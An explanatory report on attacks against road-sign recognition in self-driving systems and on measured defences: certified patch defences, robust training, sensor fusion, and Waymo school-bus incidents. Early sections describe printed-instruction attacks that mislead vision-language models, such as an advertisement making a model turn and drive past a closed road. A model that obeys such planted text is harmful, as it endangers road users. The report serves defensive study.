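Models that read text better may be more susceptible to printed attacks. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on new images to its better text recognition, and Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted because it was poor at reading text in images. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a test of 12 models for wearable devices, found that larger models were generally more susceptible and that stronger reasoning did not necessarily protect them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text on or near objects cut the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 per cent.

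The two results are compatible. Broad training seems to make a model less dependent on the fragile visual details that a shadow disturbs, while its ability to read lets an attacker mislead it with text. For a fixed set of road signs, the added robustness doesn't justify the new vulnerability, because a classifier can recognize the signs without understanding sentences. A vision-language model is easier to justify where a vehicle must understand a handwritten detour notice or a road worker's placard, but genuine instructions are also hardest to tell from false ones in those situations.

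A model's speed also matters. One of the six models that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested took 851 milliseconds per image on a server-grade processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 12 metres. A newer one took 80 milliseconds, but processors in cars are usually less powerful.

### Defences that researchers have measured

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against patches and against faint noise spread over the whole image. A network first reconstructs the image block by block, but it reconstructs attacked areas badly because it was trained on ordinary images. The software then calculates the entropy of the blocks' shares of the total error, the same measure that Guo and colleagues applied to a classifier's labels. The entropy is high when noise spreads the error evenly and low when a patch concentrates it in a few blocks. The software also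 measures how much of the total error lies in the largest connected group of blocks. If it finds a patch, it covers the area in grey, and if it finds noise, it adds corrective text to the model's prompt.

The defence improved results by an average of only 3.8 per cent against patches and 1.1 per cent against noise. It extends NutNet, which had made a detector miss nearly all real signs in the test by Ma and colleagues. The defence may also miss a printed instruction, since lettering on a board looks like many ordinary things in a street.

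Combining several models worked little better. In the companion study by Fernandez and colleagues, pooling the models' predictions lowered the patches' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, to between 58 and 64 per cent. They trace most of the weakness to the vision encoders. Two of the three models use closely related encoders, and combining them adds little protection if the same patch defeats both.

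*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a stronger result for robot arms. Its defence checks the camera's view against the arm's measurements of its own position, which the patch cannot alter. Under three patch attacks, one model completed 0 to 7 per cent of its simulated tasks without the defence and 42 to 73 per cent with it. The method would not apply directly to reading signs, because a car's measurements of its own motion could not confirm that a sign had been read correctly.

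Ling and colleagues tested two defenses against printed instructions, each in a strict and a loose form. The first told the model to ignore all text in its surroundings, or only irrelevant and harmful text. The second used text-recognition software to mask all writing, or only certain keywords. All four versions reduced the attack's success, and masking all writing worked best. But a vehicle that masks all writing cannot read street names or detour notices, and the loose versions let many attacks through because the attack signs need not contain any suspicious word.

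*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that tries to keep useful signs by comparing each text with the rest of the scene. In its driving examples, an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, the model stopped at the closed road. In a landing example, the defence rejected a sign that called a roof safe, because people were visible there. These are individual cases without a success rate, but the closed road is a useful test because a defence that only made the model ignore signs would have failed it.

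The CHAI team has proposed defences but not measured any. In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues (2026) object to filtering out all text because vehicles must read stop signs, and they point out that some legitimate signs move. Their paper also considers having vehicles accept instructions only from authenticated sources. That could work for a household robot with a few known users, but a car on a public street may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

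## A mathematical guarantee against patches

Most defences for sign recognition rest on tests against particular attacks, and such tests cannot rule out a better attack. Two early defences against patches seemed effective but failed when other researchers attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Certified robustness avoids this problem by providing a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the software's output for a given image.

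Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, gave such a guarantee for patches, and much later work builds on their method. Their attacker controls every pixel inside one square patch, can put it anywhere in the image and knows everything about the defence. The attacker cannot change any pixel outside the patch, or make the patch larger than the size the defender has planned for. If *x* is a clean image, *y* its correct label and *A*(*x*) the set of all images that such an attacker could make from *x*, the guarantee for the defended classifier *D* is:

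*D*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

PatchCleanser verifies its guarantee with a few hundred checks on the clean image instead of trying every possible patch, which would be impossible. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so it can take 256 to the power of 1,200 forms in every position.

### Masks for every position

A classifier can often recognise an object when a small part of it is hidden. If the software covers the patch with a blank mask, it removes the attack and may leave enough of the object visible to recognise. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the software needs a set of masks that includes at least one covering the patch completely, wherever it lies.

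In a row of six pixels, for example, three masks, each three pixels wide and starting at the first, third and fourth pixels, cover every possible patch two pixels wide. In general, if the masks are *m* pixels wide and start *s* pixels apart, one of them always covers a patch of width *p* as long as *m* is at least *p* + *s* − 1. The same rule applies to the height. Using fewer masks saves time, but each must then be larger and hides more of the picture. Xiang and colleagues normally used 36 masks, with six positions across and six down.

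### Why a wrong answer fails the second round

The software makes 36 copies of the camera image, puts a different mask on each and has the classifier label them all. If the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it tests the copies whose label differs from the most common one, one copy at a time. It adds each of the 36 masks separately to the copy and has the classifier label the results. If the label never changes, the software returns it. Otherwise, it tests the next copy. If every copy fails, it returns the most common label from the first round.

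Suppose an attacker wants the software to read a 30 km/h sign as 80. The guarantee holds if the classifier reads the clean image as 30 under each mask alone and under every pair of masks.

One of the masks, A, covers the whole patch. The copy with mask A contains no attacked pixels, so it is identical to a masked copy of the clean sign, and the classifier reads it as 30. The classifier therefore cannot read all 36 copies as 80. If it reads one of the other copies as 80, the software rejects that copy, because adding mask A to it leaves only the clean sign under two masks, and the label changes to 30.

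The software also cannot return the wrong label, 80, by falling back on the most common label. If 80 is the most common, the copy with mask A is in the minority, so the software tests it in the second round. Mask A has already removed the patch, so the software still reads this copy as 30 under every second mask and returns 30 before it reaches the fallback.

To certify an image, the defender checks the clean version under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs of masks (36 × 35 / 2), 666 predictions in total. If any prediction is wrong, the image gets no certificate. On the road, the software runs only the two rounds, and for an unaltered sign it often stops after the first 36 predictions.

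The check compares each prediction with the correct label, so a defender can run it on labelled test images but not on an unknown sign ahead of a car. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. It is a lower bound on the defence's accuracy on those images under any attack within the stated limit, and an estimate of how it would do on similar ones. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images outside the test set.

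On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser certified 62.1 per cent of images against a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The best earlier method had reached 26.0 per cent. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly, less than one percentage point below the same network without the defence.

This version took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, so a car approaching a sign at 50 km/h would get only two readings in time to brake gently. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 44.3 per cent. Newer processors are faster, and several of them could process the masked copies in parallel.

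### Road signs as a hard case

ImageNet photographs mostly show objects that people can recognise from many of their parts, but recognising a speed limit sign depends on one or two digits in the middle. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma et al., November 2026) showed how badly this affects the guarantee. The experiments used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with 26,640 training images of 43 kinds of sign and 2,000 of its 12,630 test images.

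They planned for a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image. On a 60-centimetre sign that fills the picture, this is a square about 9 centimetres wide. In their larger images, which are 128 by 128 pixels, the patch measures 20 by 20 pixels and each of the 36 masks measures 38 by 38. One mask hides almost nine per cent of the image, and a pair can hide twice as much.

With ordinary training, the guarantee almost vanished. A small network misclassified about 3 per cent of images when a mask lay at the border, but 50 to 59 per cent when one of the four central masks covered the symbol. One wrong prediction out of 666 is enough to deny an image a certificate. The method certified none of the 651 speed limit images, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask hides the digits.

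The remedy was to train the network on signs that each carried two masks from the defence's own set, so that it had to learn from what remained visible. In half the cases, the first mask came from the 16 positions nearest the centre. The defence and the proof did not change, because they work with any classifier. The table shows the results for the small network and for ResNet-50, a much larger standard classifier. The attacked images carried digital patches.

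| Network and training | Clean images correct, no defence | Clean images correct, with defence | Certified accuracy | Attacked images correct, no defence | Attacked images correct, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
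| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The rise from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent is large, but the starting point is unusually low because the networks in the comparison had been trained without masks. Xiang and colleagues normally trained theirs on images with two random masks. The result therefore shows that networks for road signs need masked training, but it does not show how much the new form of that training improves on the old one. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once.

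The paper reports that certifying an image takes 666 predictions, but gives no time in milliseconds. Classifying an image would take at most the same number of predictions.

On a road without attackers, the defence makes sign recognition worse. An ordinary ResNet-50 misread 0.8 per cent of clean signs, but with masked training and the defence it misread 6.3 per cent. Attacks on signs are rare, if they happen at all, so a carmaker using the defence would accept many everyday errors to prevent a few caused by attacks. Reading each sign in several images would correct some of these errors, but not those that persist as the car approaches.

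### The other 40 per cent

An image lacks a certificate if at least one of its 666 masked versions receives a wrong label, but there may still be no patch that defeats the defence on that image. The defended ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 85.7 per cent against the patches that Saxena and colleagues tried, so its accuracy on these images under the worst possible patches must lie between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. The true value is probably below the upper figure, because the patches targeted only the classifier, not the defence.

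A driver cannot treat the 60 per cent as the chance of being safe at any given sign, because the car does not know which signs would have passed the check and an attacker can choose the sign. If the certificates are concentrated on signs with distinctive shapes, the average overstates the protection of the rest. Speed-limit signs are the most likely to have less protection than the average suggests, but Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for them after masked training.

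### An answer or an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, which means the software returns the right answer despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, under which the software may give a wrong answer but must then raise an alarm.

An alarm is easier to guarantee because it takes only one round of masking. The software labels the unmasked image and the 36 masked copies, and raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the unmasked image's. If the classifier reads the clean sign correctly under each of the 36 masks, an attacker who changes the unmasked image's label always sets off the alarm, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. Certifying an image this way takes 36 masked predictions instead of 666.

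The guarantee fails when a mask alone causes a misreading. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 under some masks. If the patch lies under one of these masks and makes the classifier read 100 when uncovered, all the labels may agree and no alarm sounds.

Their method, HiCert, also uses the classifier's confidence. Misreadings caused by a mask tend to have low confidence, so HiCert raises an alarm if any masked copy has a different label or a confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every wrong label among the 36 copies has a confidence below that threshold. The proof again relies on the mask that covers the patch, because the attacker cannot influence how the classifier labels that copy. The copy sets off the alarm either because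 its label is correct and therefore differs from the attacker's, or because its label is wrong and therefore has low confidence.

The group tested HiCert on the German signs with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. HiCert achieved a certified accuracy of between 80.7 and 96.6 per cent, depending on the threshold, compared with 74.3 per cent for earlier detectors. The highest figure is close to the 97.5 per cent of clean signs that the classifier read correctly.

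These percentages are not comparable with the 60 per cent for recovery, because an image counts as certified even if its clean version sets off an alarm. With a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image and raise an alarm for each one. The study tabulates false alarms only for ImageNet, where they affect 25.6 to 83.4 per cent of correctly read images. The rates for road signs can be calculated from its other results, because a correctly read sign avoids an alarm only if all 36 copies have the right label and enough confidence, and the study gives the share of signs that meet this condition.

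| Detector | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly read clean signs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detectors | 74.3% | 24% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 29% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.7 | 87.7% | 37% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 96.6% | 59% |

A car that records an ordinary sign 108 times on its approach would get about 26 false alarms from the earlier detectors and 64 from the strictest version of HiCert. A manufacturer would need a rule for combining alarms from many images, and Zhou and colleagues leave video to later work. HiCert took 155 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone. Using only four masks cut HiCert's time to 20 milliseconds but raised the false-alarm rate on ImageNet by about five percentage points.

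The value of an alarm depends on what the system can do next. A driver-assistance system can leave the sign to the driver, but a driverless car has to get the same information from another source or slow down. An attacker who only wants to stop the car from using a sign can succeed by setting off the alarm, which is why Xiang and colleagues preferred recovery.

The study also gives some idea of how many uncertified images are vulnerable. The group's digital patches got past the earlier detectors on more than a quarter of the road signs that the detectors could not certify, and on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images. The patches were not designed to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better. A missing certificate therefore suggests that an image is vulnerable, though less reliably for road signs than for general photographs.

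### A certificate for the sign ahead

Both kinds of guarantee start from a clean image, but a car may meet a sign that already carries a patch, so it would be more useful to certify the image the camera has just taken. The car does not know the correct label, but it could try running PatchCleanser's check with the label the classifier gives the unmasked image. This check can never certify a successfully attacked image that had a certificate when clean, because the mask over the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the wrong label given to the unmasked image.

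*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026), from the group that developed HiCert, proposed a solution. The software first tests whether any pair of masks changes the label. If so, it looks for a single mask after which two more masks, in any position, do not change the label. Such a mask has probably covered the patch, and the software returns the label of the image with that mask applied. It issues a certificate only if that label also stays the same under any three additional masks. The additional masks are needed in case the first one missed the patch or the image contains another patch.

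In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, the group added patches that covered about 0.5 per cent of each image. MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1 per cent of the photographs that the undefended classifier then misread. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With patches covering 2 per cent of each image, MRCert's rate fell to 24.8 per cent.

In return, MRCert certifies fewer clean images, with 39.5 per cent certified against the larger patch compared with 53.4 per cent for PatchCURE. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. A car at 50 km/h would travel 34 metres in that time. Zhou and colleagues did not test MRCert on road signs, where the extra masks would hide even more of the central symbol.

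Even this certificate shows only that the software gives the same answer as it would for the clean sign, provided the image contains no more than the one patch assumed. If the classifier misreads the clean sign, the certificate can apply to a wrong label.

### Outside the guarantee

All these proofs depend on a mask that removes everything the attacker has changed. If the patch is larger than the defender planned for, there may be no mask that covers it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Defenders can plan for larger patches, but this lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 62.1 per cent for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image to 46.1 per cent for one covering 8 per cent and 20.5 per cent for one covering a quarter.

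The share of images that can be certified also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a smaller test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2 per cent against a square covering 1 per cent of the picture, but 49.8 per cent against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8 per cent against two such squares, compared with 63.2 per cent against one square of the same total area. Certifying an image against two patches requires checking combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that takes 66,711 predictions, compared with 666 for one patch.

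Several published physical attacks fall outside these assumptions, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Replacing the whole sign or covering it with a printed copy leaves no unaltered part for the classifier to read, and light can also change the entire sign at once. If an infrared reflection extends beyond every mask, the classifier can give all 36 masked copies the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser then accepts in the first round. This may explain why PatchCleanser so often certified wrong labels under the reflections that Sato and colleagues tested.

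The guarantee also applies only after the software has found the sign. PatchCleanser, HiCert and MRCert all work on classifiers, so if a hiding attack makes the detector miss the sign, they have nothing to mask or label. Detectors need their own guarantees, and in 2021 Xiang and Mittal, who also co-wrote PatchCleanser, proposed one against hiding attacks, called DetectorGuard.

Finally, the certificate covers one image, while a car reads a sign over a whole approach. If the car took a majority vote, the result would be guaranteed correct whenever more than half of the images had certificates. If 60 per cent of images had certificates, independently of one another, a vote over the 47 images available before gentle braking would be guaranteed correct in roughly nine approaches out of ten. But images of the same sign resemble one another, so their certificates are likely to be present or missing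 together. If they always were, only six approaches in ten would have a guarantee. Neither calculation includes the time that masking takes, and none of these studies measured certified accuracy over an approach.

### Robustness measured without a guarantee

Some defences do not guarantee worst-case performance but help against a wider range of attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* describes one example, a training method from August 2026 called LAMDA. Before training, a vision-language model describes the appearance of each kind of sign in a sentence, and a text encoder turns these sentences and the signs' names into vectors. The classifier then learns from ordinary photographs with two additional objectives. One moves its internal representation of a sign closer to the vector for that sign's description, and the other rewards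 it for treating signs with similar names as similar. The finished classifier does not use the text, so the method does not slow down sign recognition.

The team trained four networks on each of two collections of signs and tested them with shadows, natural light and stickers. LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations, while each of the nine other defences made at least one result worse. The largest gains were 12.5 percentage points under shadow (from 61.4 to 73.9 per cent, on the German signs) and 13.2 points under natural light (from 42.3 to 55.5 per cent, on the American signs). The smallest gain was one point. Accuracy on clean signs rose in seven of eight cases, whereas the certified defence lowered it.

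When the team replaced the sign descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadow fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. This suggests that the gain depends on the meaning of the descriptions and not merely on adding another training objective.

These figures depend on the attacks the team chose. The team developed all of them on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the small networks from the 2017 sticker experiment, and applied them unchanged to the classifiers under test. It did not test attacks adapted to LAMDA, which it leaves to future work. In the only physical trial, LAMDA raised the number of correct readings of a stickered speed limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16. The photographs were taken from less than 5 metres away.

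LAMDA's 73.9 per cent under shadow therefore cannot be compared directly with the 60.0 per cent that Saxena and colleagues certified. The certified figure holds for every patch within the limit, including patches that nobody has yet designed, but it does not cover shadows. LAMDA's figure applies only to the shadows in the test, and an attacker with access to the finished classifier might push it much lower.

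## What a second sensor can tell about a printed sign

Certificates and better training are both meant to make recognition from a single camera image more reliable. Sensor fusion instead combines camera data with readings from other sensors, such as lidar or radar, so that the car can check one against another. This works only if the second sensor registers what the attacker changed. With road signs it often doesn't, because a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign can be identical metal discs except for the ink on the front.

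### Position, outline, reflectivity and print

A camera records colour and brightness, so it captures both a sign's outline and its legend (the digits, words or symbol printed on it). A single image gives the sign's direction but not its distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and finds the distance by matching points between their images. If a point shifts by *d* pixels from one image to the other, its distance is *D* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the gap between the lenses. The second lens adds no information about the legend because it records the same print and stickers as the first.

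Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, which a thin film of ink hardly affects. Radar can therefore detect a metal plate beside the road, but not the print on it.

Lidar comes closest to providing a second reading. It sends out laser pulses and times their return, so a pulse that comes back after 67 nanoseconds has hit something 10 metres away. It also measures intensity, the amount of light that comes back. American rules require street signs to have retroreflective sheeting, which returns light towards its source, so signs stand out brightly from their surroundings in lidar data.

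Neel, Darwesh and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity*, used this brightness to find signs from a small campus shuttle. Their software discarded weak returns and isolated points, then looked for points on one flat surface facing the vehicle. It detected signs up to 20 metres away, but reliably only from about 10 metres, where some 40 pulses hit the sign. The octagonal stop signs appeared as hexagons. The lidar's 16 lasers point two degrees apart, so at 10 metres their lines are about 35 centimetres apart and only two or three cross a 75-centimetre sign. The team concluded that the shuttle needed a camera to tell which sign it had found.

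Ten metres was enough to stop a shuttle that drove at no more than 3 metres a second. The paper gives the required deceleration as 0.15 m/s², but its formula yields 0.45, which is still gentle. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. Lidars with more closely spaced lasers should detect a sign earlier and show its outline more clearly, so these distances apply to one small sensor from 2019 and are not the limit of the method.

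Lidar can detect some printed contrast. Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, picked out painted road markings with a 64-layer lidar, on a test track at 60 km/h and on a motorway at 100 km/h. Dark digits on reflective sheeting might show up in the same way, but they would be harder to read. A digit is small, so fewer pulses would hit it than hit a long lane marking, and the software would have to tell a 3 from an 8 instead of looking only for a line. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review of research on roadworks, reports that the angle of a sign affects how much laser light it returns, and that lidar is less sensitive than cameras to shadow, sunlight and darkness.

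| Sensor | Position | Outline | Reflectivity | Legend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction only | Yes | Colour and brightness in the available light | Yes |
| Stereo camera | Yes | Yes | As for one camera | Yes, but the same print twice |
| Lidar | Yes | Roughly, depending on the spacing of its pulses | Yes, usually at one infrared wavelength | Not in the shuttle test |
| Radar | Distance, with a coarser direction | Hardly | Strength of the radio echo | No |

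### Which errors a second sensor can correct

Lidar helps most when the camera misses a sign. If a patch or a shadow makes the camera's detector miss a stop sign, the reflective plate still appears in the lidar data, so the car can at least register that there is something it has failed to read. If the outline is sharp enough, the car could also identify the stop sign by its octagonal shape, provided no other sign in the area shares it. Lidar cannot recover the number on a missed speed limit sign, so the car can only slow down or get the limit from another source.

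A sign's outline, as measured by lidar, can expose a misreading only if the real sign and the one reported differ in shape. In the 2017 sticker experiment, a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit sign, which is rectangular in the United States, so the outline would have contradicted it. When reflected sunlight caused a 30 sign to be read as an 80, the outline would not have helped, because both signs are round. An ordinary sticker may also show up in lidar as a dull spot where it covers the reflective sheeting, which could serve as a warning. But a patch 9 centimetres wide, the size that Saxena and colleagues planned for, would usually fall between the scan lines of the shuttle's lidar.

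Lidar can help detect some false signs. It can show that an image on the road surface or a wall has no plate of its own, but a printed poster on a board is a real flat object, and only its weaker reflection might distinguish it from a genuine sign. A car that rejected every weakly reflecting sign would also ignore a road worker's handwritten board. Measuring the plate also cannot show whether a genuine sign belongs where it stands.

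Sensor fusion helps even less with a red cross painted on a roof or a tent. The emblem has no plate, so lidar detects much the same surface with or without it, apart from any difference in how the paint and the background reflect infrared. A single-wavelength lidar cannot establish that the cross is red. It could confirm that there is a vehicle under the emblem, but that would not rule out a military lorry.

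### One stop sign, three kinds of fusion

The effect of a corrupted camera reading depends partly on at what stage the software combines the sensors' data. A patch might make the camera's detector miss a stop sign that the lidar registers clearly.

In late fusion, software processes each sensor's data separately, and a rule combines the results. Suppose an attack hides a sign from the camera, but the lidar still detects a reflective plate. If the rule accepts a sign that either sensor reports, the car slows for an unidentified sign, but the same rule also accepts any false sign that fools the camera alone. If the rule requires both sensors to agree, it rejects those false signs but misses the hidden one.

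In middle fusion, one network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same with the lidar data, and a final network uses both lists to produce a result. The final network learns in training how much weight to give each list, instead of using a weighting set by hand. If the camera's numbers were nearly always enough to determine the right answer in the training data, the final network may rely on them even when a clear lidar return contradicts them.

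Early fusion combines the camera and lidar data before any network interprets them, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. The network then receives coloured points, some of which have the patch's colours. It can learn to use colour and distance together, but there is no separate lidar result that could reveal a contradiction with the camera.

None of these designs can add information that the sensors did not collect. If *c* is the camera's data and *r* the lidar's, and their errors are independent for a given sign, the odds that the sign says 30 rather than 80 are:

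P(30 | *c*, *r*) / P(80 | *c*, *r*) = [P(30) / P(80)] × [P(*c* | 30) / P(*c* | 80)] × [P(*r* | 30) / P(*r* | 80)]

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two limits are, and the others measure how much better each sensor's data fit a 30 than an 80. When the two signs look alike to the lidar, the last ratio is 1 and only the camera's data change the odds. The lidar can still help determine whether there is a sign at all. If the camera's data favour "no sign" by 20 to 1 and the lidar's favour "sign" by 50 to 1, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that a sign is there, assuming both were equally likely beforehand. On a street with many number plates and other reflectors, the lidar's ratio would be much lower.

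The same reasoning limits what a certificate could guarantee. The guarantees of PatchCleanser, HiCert and MRCert each cover a camera image. If the lidar data are identical for a 30 and an 80, a fused system is in effect choosing between the two numbers from the image alone, so a camera-only classifier could have any guarantee about the number that the fused system has. Lidar could strengthen a guarantee that the car will notice a sign, provided the attacker cannot alter the lidar data and the system accepts every plate the lidar finds.

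### Tests of fused sensors under attack

Most published attacks on fusion concern obstacles or depth, where the second sensor contributes more. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studied malicious software that alters sensor data inside the car. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion software relied heavily on the lidar's three-dimensional data, and attacks on the lidar did far more harm. Sign recognition depends on the camera, the only sensor that captures the legend, so the finding that camera attacks had little effect does not carry over to signs.

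Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested eight perception algorithms, five of which combined lidar with a camera, against false lidar signals. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked against systems that used only lidar but failed against those that also used a camera. A new attack that kept the false lidar data consistent with the camera image succeeded against all eight algorithms. A camera image determines an object's direction but not its distance, so lidar data can agree with the image and still put the object in the wrong place. A consistency check can only catch errors in what both sensors measure, and lidar measures hardly anything of a sign's legend.

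Also in 2021, Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot affect every sensor at once. They 3D-printed objects shaped so that software combining camera and lidar data would miss them. Both sensors register shape, so one change to the object affected both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extended the research to systems that also use radar. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied how early fusion responds when camera and lidar data both show the same nonexistent object. They altered the data rather than a real scene, so the study doesn't show how easily someone could produce this false agreement on a street.

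Stereo cameras can misjudge distance even without an adversarial pattern. The software has to find the same point in both images, and on a fence with identical bars it may match one bar with its neighbour, so that it measures the wrong shift between the images and calculates the wrong distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such errors in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. With one of these cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

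In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The team also showed the effect in a simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The most important result for sensor fusion is that the fault also affected a stereo-lidar model, so adding lidar does not automatically remove it. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that the errors can also arise naturally, which makes them a safety problem even without an attacker.

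Existing defences did not stop the attack. The team's own defence uses the similarity scores that the software calculates for possible matches. If several matches fit about equally well, the software can treat the distance as ambiguous instead of choosing one. For neural networks, the team changed the models rather than training them on more examples of difficult patterns. Comparing scores could also help a sign reader, which might find that 30 and 80 fit almost equally well, but a successful attack on a classifier often produces a confident wrong answer with no close rival.

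Changes to a car's own optics can also cause errors in the fused result. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with marks on the cover of one lens. The depth estimate was wrong even though the other lens was clean, because stereo needs both images and has no third to check them against. By day, two of the defences left roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the error. Retraining on scratched images did not stop an attack designed for the retrained model. The attack requires access to the car, but it shows that two sensors of the same kind can together be less reliable than one clean sensor.

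Lasers aimed at a camera can have a similar effect. According to Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026), even a fixed beam can make object recognition less accurate and disrupt how software combines camera and lidar data. The researchers built a detector for such interference that runs on a compact computer and is over 90 per cent accurate. A car that detects a corrupted camera image can rely more on lidar to avoid obstacles, though not to read signs.

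### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American school buses carry flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use cameras, lidar and radar, have had repeated trouble with these buses since September 2025. Nobody had tampered with the signals in the incidents that regulators describe, so those incidents show how a car with several kinds of sensor can respond wrongly to a sign without an attack.

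The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus whose lights were flashing and whose stop arm was out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

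Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that remaining stopped for a school bus took precedence over clearing the road.

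On this account, the cars detected the signal but responded to it wrongly. They stopped or began to stop, so they had evidently detected the bus, and a better view of the stop arm would not have changed what they did next. However, the account comes from Waymo and covers only the incidents that the company attributed to this cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, in which an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

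The car was right to wait at first, but the human check, which was meant to catch errors, led it to make one. In terms of late fusion, the human's answer overrode the car's correct decision. The fact that the car asked suggests that its software was unsure whether the signals were active, although Waymo's procedures may require a car to ask even when it is fairly sure. The board's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

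Other evidence also suggests that recognition may have played a part. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, and when a remote assistant may let a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). That month the Austin school district provided seven buses for tests with two Waymo cars in a car park, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns", according to The Verge (2026). Waymo may have wanted this data because it was not certain its cars recognised every signal, or only as a precaution.

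In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

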